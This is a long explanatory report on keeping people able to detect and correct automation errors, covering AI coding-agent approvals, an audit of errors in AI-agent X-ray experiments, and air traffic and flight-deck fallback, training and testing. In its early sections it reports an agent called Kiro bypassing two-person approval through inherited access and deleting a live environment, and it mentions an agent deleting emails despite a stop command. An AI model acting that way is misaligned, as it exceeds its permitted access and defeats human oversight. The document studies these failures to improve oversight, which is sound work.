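On this evidence, asking for approval more often mainly produces more approvals. One reason is that users find ways to avoid frequent requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can avoid the requests by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, but this takes effort to set up. They can also switch the requests off. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports that 62% of users had at least once turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

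The same article summarises *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code. As people used the agents for longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. They may have become less careful, or they may have learned which tasks the agents did well. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations without a count of the errors that the reviewers missed.

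Users could catch more errors with fewer requests if the requests were better chosen. Suppose a filter shows users only the riskiest commands, and they block 17% of the dangerous ones they see, as testers did early in a session. If they saw every command in a long session, they might block only 5%. Users would then block more dangerous commands with the filter as long as it showed them at least 30% of those commands. This is a modest requirement, but the calculation assumes that the number of requests caused the difference between the two figures. Testing that assumption would require randomly assigning similar users more or fewer checkpoints and counting the errors they catch.

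Human approval can stop an agent's mistake only if the agent has to wait for it, however many approvers are required. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned an agent called Kiro to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's access rights, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a service in mainland China was unavailable for about 13 hours.

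### Interrupting the agent

As users gain experience with AI agents, they appear to move from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it. Blockchain News reports figures from a study Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

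Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual. They may have learned to recognize trouble, and watching for it would be a better use of attention than reading every request. But they also let the agent work for longer at a time. If their turns last about twice as long, they may interrupt no more often per minute than beginners. People who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request instead.

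Part of the change may be due to settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, notes that Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time. Users who wanted the agent to act more independently had to change the settings, and may have done so as they learned how.

Users may interrupt an agent to add a detail or change the goal, or may stop it when it was right. These figures therefore show that people interrupt agents, but not how many errors they catch by doing so. The stop command also has to work, as the deleted emails showed.

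### Reviewing plans and results

Users look more critically at plans than at single commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time, according to Anthropic. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the work in terms of what the user wants. However, users may reject a sound plan out of preference, so the 39% figure does not measure how many errors they detect. A plan also shows only what the agent intends to do. The PocketOS agent's task was routine, and a sensible plan for it could have left out what the token allowed the agent to do.

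Reviewing the result can catch errors in execution only if they leave a trace in what the user sees. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, whose own experiments are described below, cite work by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah on systems that carry out research and write it up. Failures were often hard to detect from the finished paper alone, and people found them much more effectively when they also had the code and a full record of the steps. This makes review slower, and a user who has to read everything the agent did may save little time by delegating.

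### Who caught the errors in three X-ray experiments

A full record also lets people trace errors through a whole piece of work. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, did this for three experiments, totalling more than 50 active hours, at a US government laboratory. One scientist worked with a team of Claude Code agents to map how microscopic rods pack together in a thin film. A lead agent divided the work among four specialists, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and produced reports and plots.

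The researchers then had an AI model search the messages for every correction, meaning a point at which someone showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. For each correction, the model identified who introduced the error and who fixed it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrections** | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Introduced by the scientist | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Introduced by the lead agent | 53 | 73 | 64 |
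| Introduced by specialist agents | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Caught by the scientist | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Caught by the lead agent | 41 | 66 | 69 |
| Caught by specialist agents | 29 | 82 | 48 |
| Fixed by the scientist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed by the lead agent | 27 | 25 | 22 |
| Fixed by specialist agents | 9 | 31 | 30 |

Some errors had no message that introduced them. The table shows far fewer fixes than corrections, mainly because 32% to 41% of the corrections only required someone to change a mistaken belief. It also leaves out fixes reported in the same message as the correction.

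The scientist caught 57 of the 392 errors but made only one of the listed fixes, which was to the program connecting the agents to the instrument. Detection and correction were largely separate jobs, as they are for air traffic controllers and engineers. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants.

The scientist often caught errors by looking at plots and asking whether they made physical sense. In the third experiment, the lead agent had confirmed that the smallest allowed distance between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, but the scientist noticed on a plot of the results that the measurements still fell on a 0.05 mm grid. The specialist agent that chose the positions then found and corrected the fault in its program.

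Agents more often found problems in code, logs and files. They also corrected the scientist, who had given the wrong data folder, entered one value that was off by a factor of ten, and said no data existed when there were files on the disk. Luthra and colleagues support this division of labour with examples rather than counts of who caught each kind of error, so it is plausible but not firmly established.

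Other AI models and people checked parts of the audit. Two OpenAI models each reviewed all 392 chains from error to correction and accepted 84% and 79% of them. A human annotator accepted 18 of 21. The annotators' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, so the human check was not fully independent. Individual attributions may well be wrong, but only a great many mistakes would overturn the finding that the scientist seldom made the correction.

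A more serious limit is that the audit could count only errors that somebody caught. The scientist made 15% of the catches, but we don't know what share of all errors the scientist noticed, or how many the whole team missed. The audit also had no comparison without a scientist, so the agents might eventually have found some of the errors the scientist caught.

Even the pattern of who catches which errors is uncertain, because the study covered only three experiments, one scientist and one kind of agent system. In the second experiment, the lead agent's working context could hold only a fifth as much text as in the other two, and the system had to condense its record of the conversation 21 times, rather than once or twice. The specialists caught 59% of the errors in that experiment and the scientist only 5%. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the smaller context may have been responsible.

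The scientist also had a familiar way to take over, which many users of agents lack. The instrument's ordinary controls remained available throughout, and closing the connecting program would have cut the agents off at once. The instrument's usual limits on motor movement were the main protection against unsafe commands, but the agent that ran the instrument still asked permission even for a small change to a sample's name.

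## Preparing displays, procedures and operators for errors

Operators must already have a way to take over by hand, such as the ordinary controls in the X-ray experiments, when an error occurs. A controller who has just noticed a wrong label on the radar has no time to redesign the display, write a procedure or learn a new skill.

The best way to prepare for an error depends on whether operators would otherwise fail to detect, understand or correct it. For example, a clearer warning does little to help a controller who notices immediately that the radar has failed but has never worked without it.

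### Making a silent failure visible

The control centres where Shorrock and Straeter held interviews told controllers about failures in different ways, and controllers got no notice of some failures.

| What failed | What told the controller |
|---|---|
| Processing that combines several radars, at one centre | A yellow cross over the frozen radar picture |
| The same processing, at another centre | The words "antenna off" in a window on the display |
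| Flight plan processing | A message telling controllers to coordinate by hand |
| A single workstation | A fallback display that looks different and has fewer functions |
| Radio or telephone | Often nothing, until the controller tried to speak |
| Timely printing of flight strips | Nothing, until the controller suspected that strips were late |

The yellow cross is a good warning because it covers the misleading picture. A frozen radar picture looks like a working one for several seconds, and a controller watching the traffic may not read a message elsewhere on the screen. Radio failure is the worst case in the table because the controller may discover it just when an aircraft needs an instruction. An automatic test of the line every few seconds could reveal the failure earlier.

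Signs of data integrity show operators which of the displayed information is doubtful. At one centre, the shape and colour of each aircraft's symbol showed the quality of its radar track, so a controller could distrust one aircraft's position without distrusting the whole display. But such signs cover only the errors their designers thought to test for. If two aircraft had swapped labels but excellent radar tracks, the display would mark both as sound. To catch that error, the system would have to compare each label with an independent source, such as a callsign transmitted by the aircraft.

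Adding a monitor also adds something that can fail. Christopher Wickens pointed out in 1992 that automating a function gives people at least three things to watch: the function, the device that performs it and the indicator that shows whether the device is working. If each works on 99% of days and they fail independently, at least one will fail on about 3% of days. A failed indicator can be hard to notice, since a warning light with a burnt-out bulb looks the same as one that is off because all is well. Designers can make such failures easier to notice by having the display show continuously that it is working, for example with a small clock on the radar picture that stops when the picture freezes.

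The interviews record what the centres had installed. They do not measure how much sooner controllers noticed failures because of it.

### Ranking alarms and recording changes

Operators who know that something is wrong may still be unable to tell from a long list of alarms where to start. Engineers at one centre received many warnings, most of which needed no action because the system corrected itself. Staff there also discovered that error messages from a faulty component could congest a local network and disable forty adjacent workstations. The engineers would have received only one warning, which they could easily have missed among the others. The centre has since dealt with this hazard, but it shows why alarms need to be ranked by consequence, rather than listed in order of time or with equal weight for every component.

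Singer and Dekker (2000), in *Pilot Performance During Multiple Failures*, compared airliner-style warning systems by having pilots deal with several failures at once. Pilots managed better when the system helped them identify which failure to deal with first. This help improves diagnosis rather than detection, because pilots who see an unranked list of failures already know that something is wrong. Ranking the failures depends on designers having foreseen which ones cause which others, so a ranking could mislead pilots when the combination is new.

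Engineers at the control centres also had a diagram of the whole system, with coloured icons arranged in layers. They could start from a service that had stopped and work down to the component responsible. Shorrock and Straeter warn that diagnosis can still be very difficult when several things fail together.

When automation is working as designed, the operator needs to see which mode it is in and how it entered that mode. An example is the aircraft that kept climbing because its autopilot had already begun to capture the first of two altitudes. A useful display would show that the autopilot was still following the first altitude and had not accepted the second. It would also include a short history showing that the mode had changed just before the pilot entered the new altitude. The display should also state in plain words what the aircraft will do next.

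### Two tests of flight-deck support

A list of failed components leaves pilots to work out what they can still do with the aircraft. *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management* (Reitsma, 2025) tested two ways of helping pilots handle malfunctions. The work was meant for reduced-crew airliners, in which one pilot would have to do what two do now.

The aid in the first test was an electronic checklist that could perform some of the steps itself. Current electronic checklists take the pilot through the actions one at a time. With the new one, the pilot could read the steps, then either command the system to perform a whole sequence or do them by hand. The system did not operate the flight controls. Reitsma had estimated that a system could perform 39% of all checklist items, and pilots' checklist completion times fell by about as much as that estimate predicted.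 If every item took equally long, a ten-minute checklist would take about six minutes.

The automated checklist made correction faster but did not improve pilots' understanding. Pilots who used it made decisions comparable to those of pilots with the existing system, and in both conditions pilots sometimes decided without fully understanding certain hazards or operating rules.

In the second test, which addressed understanding, 32 airline pilots flew four scenarios in which they had to change their plans. Experimental displays showed how the state of the aircraft and its surroundings affected where it could go. For instance, an aircraft with a failed anti-icing system has to avoid some clouds. The displays included a map, a vertical view, a view of time and speed, and an overview of which functions still worked.

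Pilots made better-informed decisions with the experimental displays and took a more active part in replanning. One reason was that these displays drew the dangerous areas described in weather warnings. The warnings usually give the areas as coordinates, which pilots using current displays struggled to place on a map, and they overlooked options as a result.

The better decisions did not necessarily come sooner. Some pilots also seemed to rely too much on the colours that marked airports and airspace, avoiding places without fully understanding why. This could become serious if the marking were wrong, because pilots cannot check a red marking unless the reason for it is easy to find. Reitsma recommends using highly reliable data and training pilots to question it, but notes that the extra checking might use up the time the automated checklist saves.

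### A fallback that people can use

Operators also need a way to keep working while the automation is out of service. At one control centre, the sector assistant's display always uses a single radar. If the processing that combines several radars fails, the controllers can immediately use that display, which is beside them, while they restore their own.

Controllers need to know the gaps in this fallback in advance. A single radar may cover less of the airspace, and the labels no longer show the height at which each aircraft should leave the sector. The automatic warnings of short-term conflicts between aircraft also stop. A controller who forgot that the warnings had stopped could take their absence to mean that no aircraft were in conflict, when the failure had already made the work harder.

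Interviewees at one centre pointed out that backup equipment can itself fail unnoticed. Controllers at another centre used the backup telephone system for practice twice a month, which also tested it. The layout of the control room can also help. At the centres in the study, even a major failure would normally affect only every other display, so a controller could share a neighbour's.

A control that lets operators override the automation has to work in every mode and show operators that it has worked, unlike the control column at Nagoya or the stop command for the agent that deleted emails. Designers can check this by trying the override in each mode and while the automation is busy.

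The plan should cover the return to automation. At one centre, controllers write flight strips by hand when the flight data system fails, and returning to electronic strips adds work. Managers may have to cut traffic below the level that controllers have been handling manually, or stop new arrivals again. Full recovery may have to wait until late at night. After a failure of the main radio system, the whole control room switches back to the main system at the same time, because its transmitters could otherwise interfere with the backup receivers.

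### Procedures for known faults and for unclear ones

An event-based procedure starts from a particular fault, such as the loss of secondary radar, and lists what to do about it. A symptom-based procedure starts from what the operator can observe, such as an aircraft that does not seem to be following instructions. The nuclear industry introduced the distinction because operators could not cope with too many event-based procedures in one situation, and because choosing the wrong one could have serious consequences.

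For the aircraft that seems to ignore instructions, a symptom-based procedure might read as follows (the steps are an illustration, not taken from any centre):

1. Stop relying on the labels of the aircraft involved.
2. Give the aircraft different altitudes and have the pilots confirm them by radio.
3. Ask each pilot in turn to make the aircraft's symbol stand out on the radar.
4. Tell the supervisor, who asks whether other controllers see the same problem.
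5. Confirm the identity of other aircraft before giving instructions that depend on their labels.

The steps are useful whether the cause is a database error, a software fault or a pilot who answered a call meant for someone else. An event-based procedure for a database error could be shorter and more exact, but the controller would first have to know that the database was at fault.

Symptom-based procedures therefore suit the period before diagnosis, after which operators can switch to event-based ones. A symptom-based procedure has to be cautious because it must be safe under several possible explanations, and this caution usually takes extra time or reduces traffic. The procedure also works only if the operator recognises the symptom, which the second Lion Air crew did not.

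Following the right procedure for one fault can also make another worse. For example, a crew may get a warning to shut down an overheating engine, but the checklist is written for cases where the other engine is working properly. Event-based procedures need a reminder to check such assumptions when more than one thing has failed.

All the centres in the EUROCONTROL interviews had procedures for aircraft emergencies, but only two had procedures for failures of their own systems. One of these had written "fallback briefs" for every fault scenario it had identified in its risk assessments, such as a radar failure on all workstations. Each brief set out the main effects of a failure on the service and the steps needed to keep traffic safe. Controllers, the watch supervisor and the watch manager had different versions, because they needed different information. Staff had used some of the briefs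 successfully and kept them under review.

The other centre had checklists at every workstation for using the backup system. At a centre that had neither, some controllers said checklists would be useful. It already had checklists for fires and bomb threats, so the format would have been familiar.

Operators may be unable to follow a procedure even when one has been written. Controllers might not know the existing procedures and might have had no refresher training. Support staff were expected to look them up during a failure, which is sensible if someone is free to do it. The briefs covered only the faults found in the risk assessment. At the centres generally, staff dealt with unusual problems as best they could until somebody wrote a procedure, and they would probably restrict traffic severely if a failure was entirely new.

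The phrase "used successfully" is also weak evidence of how much the briefs helped, because nobody compared similar failures with and without them. Experienced controllers might have recovered anyway. The briefs are clearly meant to help controllers correct a failure, but they don't help them detect a silent one.

### Telling people about bias

A simple form of training is to explain automation bias and tell people to check what the automation recommends. Shorrock and Straeter report that Mosier and Skitka tried this in work published in 1998. The instruction reduced errors of commission among students but had no significant effect on experienced pilots. This may mean that people should learn to look for confirming evidence early, before they have worked with reliable automation for years and found that they seldom need it.

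The results are consistent with that idea but do not establish it. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another may be about the same size in both, particularly if the groups are small. Pilots and students also differ in ways other than their experience of automation. For an airline, a lecture on bias is a poor substitute for measures that change what its pilots do.

The students' gain was also in judging recommendations, not in noticing silent failures.

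### Letting people experience automation errors

Another approach is to let the automation fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, compared this with a warning alone. Twenty-four people learned to run a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. All of them knew the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it make wrong diagnoses during training.

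The researchers then recorded which readings each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis. They could compare these with the readings needed to verify it, a standard that many complacency experiments lack. People who had experienced the aid's errors checked significantly more readings, but still not all the ones they needed. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked the least.

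Experiencing errors improved the checking that a correct diagnosis depends on. The experiment is weaker evidence that such experience prevents wrong actions, because few people had the opportunity to take one.

In *Experience of automation failures in training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) examined whether the benefit carries over to a different kind of error. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process. For one group, the automation was fully reliable. For another, it detected faults but sometimes diagnosed them wrongly. For the third, it sometimes missed faults. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with automation that made both kinds of error.

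People who had trained with automation that missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Their training may even have encouraged this, because whenever the automation had reported a fault, its diagnosis had been right. They had therefore learned to look for faults it didn't report and to believe its diagnosis when it did report one. By the end of the test, the groups also no longer differed in how much they trusted the automation.

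Trainers should therefore include each important kind of error that the automation can make, because practice with one may not protect against the others. Since designers cannot foresee every kind, trainers could also vary the errors and ask trainees to explain how they would check the automation's output in each case. The two experiments do not show whether this would produce a more general habit of checking.

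Instructors tend to favour learning from errors too. For *Error Management Training*, Thomas and Petrilli (2004) interviewed 14 experienced airline instructors and check captains. They recommended exposing pilots to errors and the resulting problems, with structured, hands-on practice in solving them. They wanted this included in ordinary ground, simulator and flight training rather than taught as a separate course. A debriefing afterwards should cover the errors worth discussing.

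Thomas and Petrilli focused mainly on pilots' own errors, and the interviews record expert opinion rather than results. But their emphasis on debriefing matters because exposure to errors is not enough on its own. Someone who encounters a wrong diagnosis gains no useful experience from it unless they learn that it was wrong.

### Practising without the automation

Manual practice can help operators detect failures and recover from them, but each purpose needs different exercises. To improve detection, people need to learn how the process normally responds, as Kessel and Wickens's participants did when they controlled a task by hand before monitoring it. Shorrock and Straeter also cite a 1992 finding by Parasuraman that people detected failures better if they took manual control at intervals. To improve recovery, people have to practise the job as it will be after a failure, with the traffic,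 missing information and backup equipment they would have then.

Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, recommended "turn-it-off training" for aircrews in 1985. The nearest equivalent for controllers is training in procedural control, which keeps aircraft apart without radar by using pilots' reports and fixed separations. At two of the centres, only the older controllers had learned it. One controller called EUROCONTROL's procedural control course very helpful and wanted it kept as training for system failures.

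Elsewhere, training for equipment failures varied widely. At two centres, new controllers practised handling the loss of all radar or of only the secondary radar, and repeated this every year. At another, controllers had refresher training for aircraft emergencies but none for failures of their own equipment. Interviewees at one centre said it had only just enough people to cover the working positions, so it was difficult to release anyone for the simulator. Reliable equipment reduces practice further, because controllers no longer get it from real failures.

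Joint exercises can help with the differences in language between controllers and engineers. One centre trained the two groups together, and Shorrock and Straeter recommend this. In a good exercise, the controller would report only what is visible on the display, and the engineer would work out the fault from that report.

### The Man4Gen problem-solving strategy

Training cannot include every combination of faults, so the European research project Man4Gen (2012–2016) tried to teach airline crews a general strategy for situations that no procedure covers.

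The Man4Gen project began by observing how crews dealt with a bird strike and other difficulties in simulators. According to its *Final Report Summary*, crews differed considerably in how well they judged whether they had to act at once. Some thought they had to land on the nearest runway, while others later agreed that they should have taken more time once the engines were stable. The poorer crews skipped planning and had problems later in the flight. Such comparisons cannot show that planning caused the better performance, because a capable crew may find it easier to plan.

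The researchers turned these observations into six steps:

1. Stabilise the flight path.
2. Deal with immediate threats.
3. Make a short-term plan, and gain time if possible.
4. Identify the situation, including what is uncertain.
5. Take appropriate actions and check their effects.
6. Make a long-term plan.

Crews should normally go through the first three steps once and then repeat the last three as they learn more. Common airline methods tend to be linear, with diagnosis near the beginning. Man4Gen's strategy puts safety and time first and allows for revising the diagnosis.

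*Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (Mohrmann and Field, 2017, revised June 2026) reports a test with 14 two-pilot crews. Three crews had no training in the strategy, seven had only the training, and four had the training and a display of risks. The display showed how faults affected matters such as control, performance and endurance, and which flight phases would be most dangerous.

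The trained crews received a briefing document by email, a two-hour session with case studies, and a card listing the steps. They then practised on a simulated approach with a severe fuel leak. The untrained crews flew the same approach so that both groups had about the same amount of time in the simulator.

In the test flight, the oil in the right engine began to overheat after take-off. Lightning then damaged the left engine's thrust control and part of the autothrust. The left engine would then run near full power, or at idle once the crew had extended the landing gear or the wing slats. The autothrust could still control that engine in one mode, but disconnected when the crew selected any of several common autopilot modes. Thunderstorms were approaching the departure airport, but the aircraft had fuel for several hours.

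If the oil became hot enough, the crew got a warning to shut down the right engine. Doing so would have left them with only the engine they could barely control. The researchers counted keeping the right engine running or restarting it as desirable, although this went against the procedure on the display. They scored each crew on 30 such actions and decisions, not all of which were possible in one flight.

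| Group | Crews | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training or display | 3 | 65% | 57–70% |
| Strategy training | 7 | 65% | 43–77% |
| Strategy training and risk display | 4 | 74% | 67–83% |

The groups did not differ significantly, but with so few crews, this is weak evidence about whether the training works. On a standard rank test, the untrained crews and the seven crews with training alone would have differed significantly only if nearly every crew in one group had outscored every crew in the other. A single crew also has a large effect on the averages. Without the crew that scored 43%, the group with training alone would have averaged 68%.

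The training did not produce the intended behaviour either. Crews with training alone spent about three minutes longer on immediate threats than untrained crews, although the researchers had hoped they would spend more time on the later steps. Even this difference may be slight, because the method counted each isolated observation as three minutes of activity, and one additional remark or action could account for it.

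Crews with the risk display and crews with training alone spent similar amounts of time on appropriate actions and long-term planning once the researchers divided overlapping time between activities. Before that adjustment, crews with the display appeared to spend about 20 minutes more on appropriate actions and 19 minutes more on long-term planning. The display was built into a German A320 simulator, while all seven crews with training alone appear to have flown in a Dutch A330 simulator, judging by their identification numbers. Any difference between the groups could therefore partly reflect the aircraft, the airline or the research team.

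Across all 14 crews, Mohrmann and Field found that crews spending more time on long-term planning tended to score better overall. Crews that spent more time on short-term planning managed their route worse. None of these relationships remained significant after correction for the many comparisons. The causation could also run in the other direction, since a crew in trouble has to keep making short-term plans.

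The experiment therefore does not show that a general strategy improves diagnosis or recovery in an unfamiliar failure. It does suggest that a short course may not be enough, because most trained crews remembered the strategy only partway through the flight, and some then went back over steps they had already taken. Mohrmann and Field suggest starting the training months in advance, with more practice and more varied cases. They also propose testing the same crews before and after training. This would remove differences in ability between groups, but the second flight would need a new problem of similar difficulty, and some crews would have to make both flights without the training to show how much crews improve through practice alone.

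## Testing whether operators can manage automation errors

Operators can have a good display, a written procedure and training and still fail to manage an automation error. To find out whether they can, someone has to test them with errors or study the errors they have already met at work.

### How to run a test

Suppose a ferry company wants to know whether its bridge officers would notice the kind of failure that put the Royal Majesty aground. It could test them in a ship simulator as follows:

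1. Choose credible errors. The company looks through incident reports and risk assessments, and picks a GPS that silently switches to dead reckoning.
2. Define the time before harm. If the current pushes the ferry sideways at one knot and the edge of the channel is 500 metres away, the officers have about 16 minutes, less the time the ferry takes to turn back.
3. Seed the fault. The instructor triggers it partway through an ordinary crossing without warning the officers. Other crossings have no fault.
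4. Record each stage separately. Observers note when an officer first doubts the position, what the officer thinks is wrong and what the officer does.
5. Confirm the final state. The ferry should be back in the channel, and nobody should still be steering by the false position.

The size of an error matters as well as its type. Gawron describes a 1977 simulator study by Gai and Curry in which pilots detected larger instrument errors sooner. The study had only two pilots, but a company that tests its officers with a sudden jump in position should still not assume that they would notice a slow drift. Tests can also easily omit partial failures. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a review for the FAA by regulators, industry and researchers, notes complaints that some airline training programmes did not adequately cover partial failures and uncertain situations.

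The tester also has to know what recovery is possible. A test that counted only a safe landing as recovery would have failed the crew of United Airlines Flight 232, which lost all three hydraulic systems that moved its flight controls. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a report sponsored by the FAA, describes how the crew steered with engine power and crash-landed at Sioux City, where 185 of the 296 people on board survived. After other qualified pilots had tried the same thing in a simulator, investigators concluded that nobody could have landed the aircraft successfully on a runway.

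When experimenters tell operators about a fault, they test only whether the operators can correct it. Sarter and colleagues criticise research on airliners with one pilot at the controls for a similar reason. Some proposals let that pilot call someone on the ground for help, which assumes that the pilot has noticed the problem. Most of the experiments used simple events, such as a diversion for bad weather, which are poor tests of whether a lone pilot would notice a problem that develops slowly without an alert.

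### What to measure

| | What to record | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of errors noticed in time, time to first suspicion, and the cue that prompted it | An action taken for another reason can look like a response. |
| Understanding | What the operator thinks is wrong, what they still trust, and what evidence they checked | A question during the run can reveal that something is wrong. |
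| Correction | Time to first action, wrong actions, side effects, time left before harm, and final state | Departing from the procedure may be the right decision. |
| Unnecessary intervention | Actions taken against automation that was right, and what they cost | A test that has a fault in every run can miss these. |

The measured detection rate depends on which cue operators must notice. In a 2017 simulator study that Sarter and colleagues cite, crews faced unreliable airspeed readings. Among two-pilot crews, 67% noticed a light warning that the readings disagreed before a more obvious warning, such as the overspeed clacker, occurred. The figure was 56% for crews with one pilot resting and 33% for pilots flying alone. If the researchers had counted detection at any time, this difference might not have appeared, because the later warnings could have alerted crews that missed the light.

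Some apparent detections may be coincidences. In Beringer and Harris's study of pilots of small aircraft, response times to a slow change in the angle of the nose ranged from 0.33 seconds to almost 74 seconds, according to Gawron. At 0.2 degrees a second, the nose would have moved less than a tenth of a degree in 0.33 seconds. The quickest pilot can hardly have noticed and reacted to so small a change, so either the pilot acted for another reason or the figure is wrong. Runs without a fault would show how often pilots take the same action anyway.

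Understanding is harder to record because it may produce no visible action. Testers can pause the simulator at set moments in every run, with or without a fault, and ask the operator what they think is happening. They can also listen to crew members talk to each other. Interviews afterwards are useful, but testers should check them against the recordings because memory is unreliable, as the false engine fire showed.

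Vreuls's autopilot study, which Gawron also reviews, recorded three inappropriate responses. Some pilots misidentified the axis that had failed, some disconnected the wrong axis, and some disconnected the whole autopilot. Misidentifying the axis is a failure of understanding, while disconnecting the wrong one could be a slip of the hand. Disconnecting the whole autopilot gives the pilot more to do but may be a sensible precaution, so a tester should not automatically score it as badly as the others.

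Compliance with procedures is an equally imperfect standard. On Qantas Flight 32, according to Sarter and colleagues, the displayed procedure was to balance the aircraft by moving fuel from the undamaged right wing to the leaking left wing. The crew ignored it because the leak explained the imbalance. An assessor who counted only completed steps would have marked them down for skipping the procedure.

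People can also reach the same final state in different ways. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group analysed observations of normal airline flights and found that pilots landed after 97% of unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft's speed, path or configuration is not properly under control near the runway. Of all these approaches, 87% ended in a landing within all limits and 10% in a landing that exceeded one, for example by being slightly long. Pilots abandoned only 3%, although airlines generally want them to abandon such approaches. A test scored on safe landings would therefore miss nearly all of the doubtful decisions. Abandoning the landing also carried risks, since 98% of those manoeuvres exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

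Testers can also take an aid away and see how operators work without it. Kerstholt and Passenier gave each of 30 maritime students one of two diagnostic aids that offered the same advice. Students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions than those whose aid required them to enter readings themselves. When the researchers removed both aids, the students who had been entering readings tackled problems in a more structured way.

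### Which stage to improve

Suppose operators detect 80% of seeded faults in time. They correctly diagnose 70% of the detected faults and recover from 90% of those. They also recover from half of the faults they misdiagnose, through a generic action such as slowing the ferry. Overall, they recover from 0.8 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 62%, of seeded faults.

Of 1,000 runs, 376 would end in failure. The operator would miss the fault in 200 of them, misdiagnose it and fail to recover in 120, and diagnose it correctly but still fail to recover in 56. The table shows the effect of halving the failures at one stage without changing the others.

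| What improves | From | To | Overall recovery | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 90% | 70.2% | 7.8 points |
| Recovery after a wrong diagnosis | 50% | 75% | 68.4% | 6.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis | 70% | 85% | 67.2% | 4.8 points |
| Recovery after a correct diagnosis | 90% | 95% | 65.2% | 2.8 points |

Better detection improves recovery most because operators don't recover from errors they haven't noticed. Better diagnosis helps less than a better generic action, since half of the operators who misdiagnose the error recover anyway.

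This ranking assumes that operators recover from the newly detected errors as often as from the others, which they may not do if a new display reveals those errors only at the last moment. If operators recovered from only half of the extra errors they detected, the gain would fall to 5 points, and the generic action would be the better investment. The company should also compare costs, because a card listing three safe actions is much cheaper than a new bridge display.

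The recovery rate doesn't include unnecessary interventions. Officers who stopped the ferry at the slightest doubt would recover from more errors but might never keep to the timetable.

### The first unexpected failure

Operators may work for years without a serious automation error and then face one unexpectedly. This is the hardest kind of failure to study because each participant can experience a first failure only once. Afterwards, they know that the automation can fail and that researchers are studying their response. Researchers can collect more data from each participant by introducing faults often, but this makes participants more watchful than they would be at work.

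Repeated tests have a similar problem. Trainers told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that the exercises pilots must fly by hand are well known and repetitive, and may not measure their skill in other situations. If pilots know that the engine will fail just after take-off, their performance partly reflects their memory of the test.

Researchers can place each person's first fault late in a long, ordinary session and report its results separately from those of later faults. If participants agree beforehand, researchers can also withhold the purpose of the study until it is over. The main drawback is that this approach requires many participants. Suppose 60% of operators would detect a fault with the old display and 80% with a new one. With one fault per person, a study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding that difference. Many simulator studies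 have fewer than 20 crews in total.

A perfect score in a small test is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a team manages the errors in all 30 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 10%. A team that fails one time in ten would have about a 4% chance of managing all 30. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

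The runs must also be independent. If ten crews each do three runs, only ten runs are first encounters, because the later ones test crews that have already been warned. Ten first encounters without a failure leave an upper bound on the failure rate of about 26%. The bound also applies only to the kinds of error in the test. For example, thirty good responses to a false GPS position are poor evidence of how officers would handle a steering computer that turns the ship the wrong way.

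### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks | Isolating the effect of one change, with many people meeting the same error | Participants are often novices with little to lose, and errors are frequent. |
| Simulators | Testing trained operators on errors too dangerous to seed at work | There are usually few crews, and they expect something to happen. |
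| Incident reports | Revealing real errors that nobody had thought to test | Most successful recoveries are missing. |
| Routine operational data | Showing what happens in large numbers of ordinary operations | The data often do not show why people acted as they did. |

These sources are most useful together. The ferry company could find a credible error in incident reports and test how its officers handle it in the simulator. It could then use voyage records to estimate how often similar errors happen. A laboratory experiment could compare two displays by testing them on far more people than the company employs.

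In routine data, a departure from the plan is often not an error. Sarter and colleagues cite a finding that only 12% of flights on one type of arrival procedure fully followed the prescribed route and heights. In a separate analysis of reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, more than 40% of departures from such procedures were intentional. Flight data could show that an aircraft was too high, but someone would have to ask the crew whether they had missed an instruction or were allowing for other traffic.

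### Recoveries that nobody records

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found very few sources of data on pilots and controllers overcoming difficult situations. Most safety data describe what went wrong. Many interviewees also thought pilots' manual skills might be declining, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect specific data on those skills.

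The group's own figures show that accident records leave out many equipment malfunctions. Malfunctions occurred in 20% of the normal flights that observers recorded and in over 50% of the major incidents the group reviewed, but investigators named them as a factor in only 15% of the accidents. The group regarded the major incidents as cases in which pilots dealt with the malfunction successfully.

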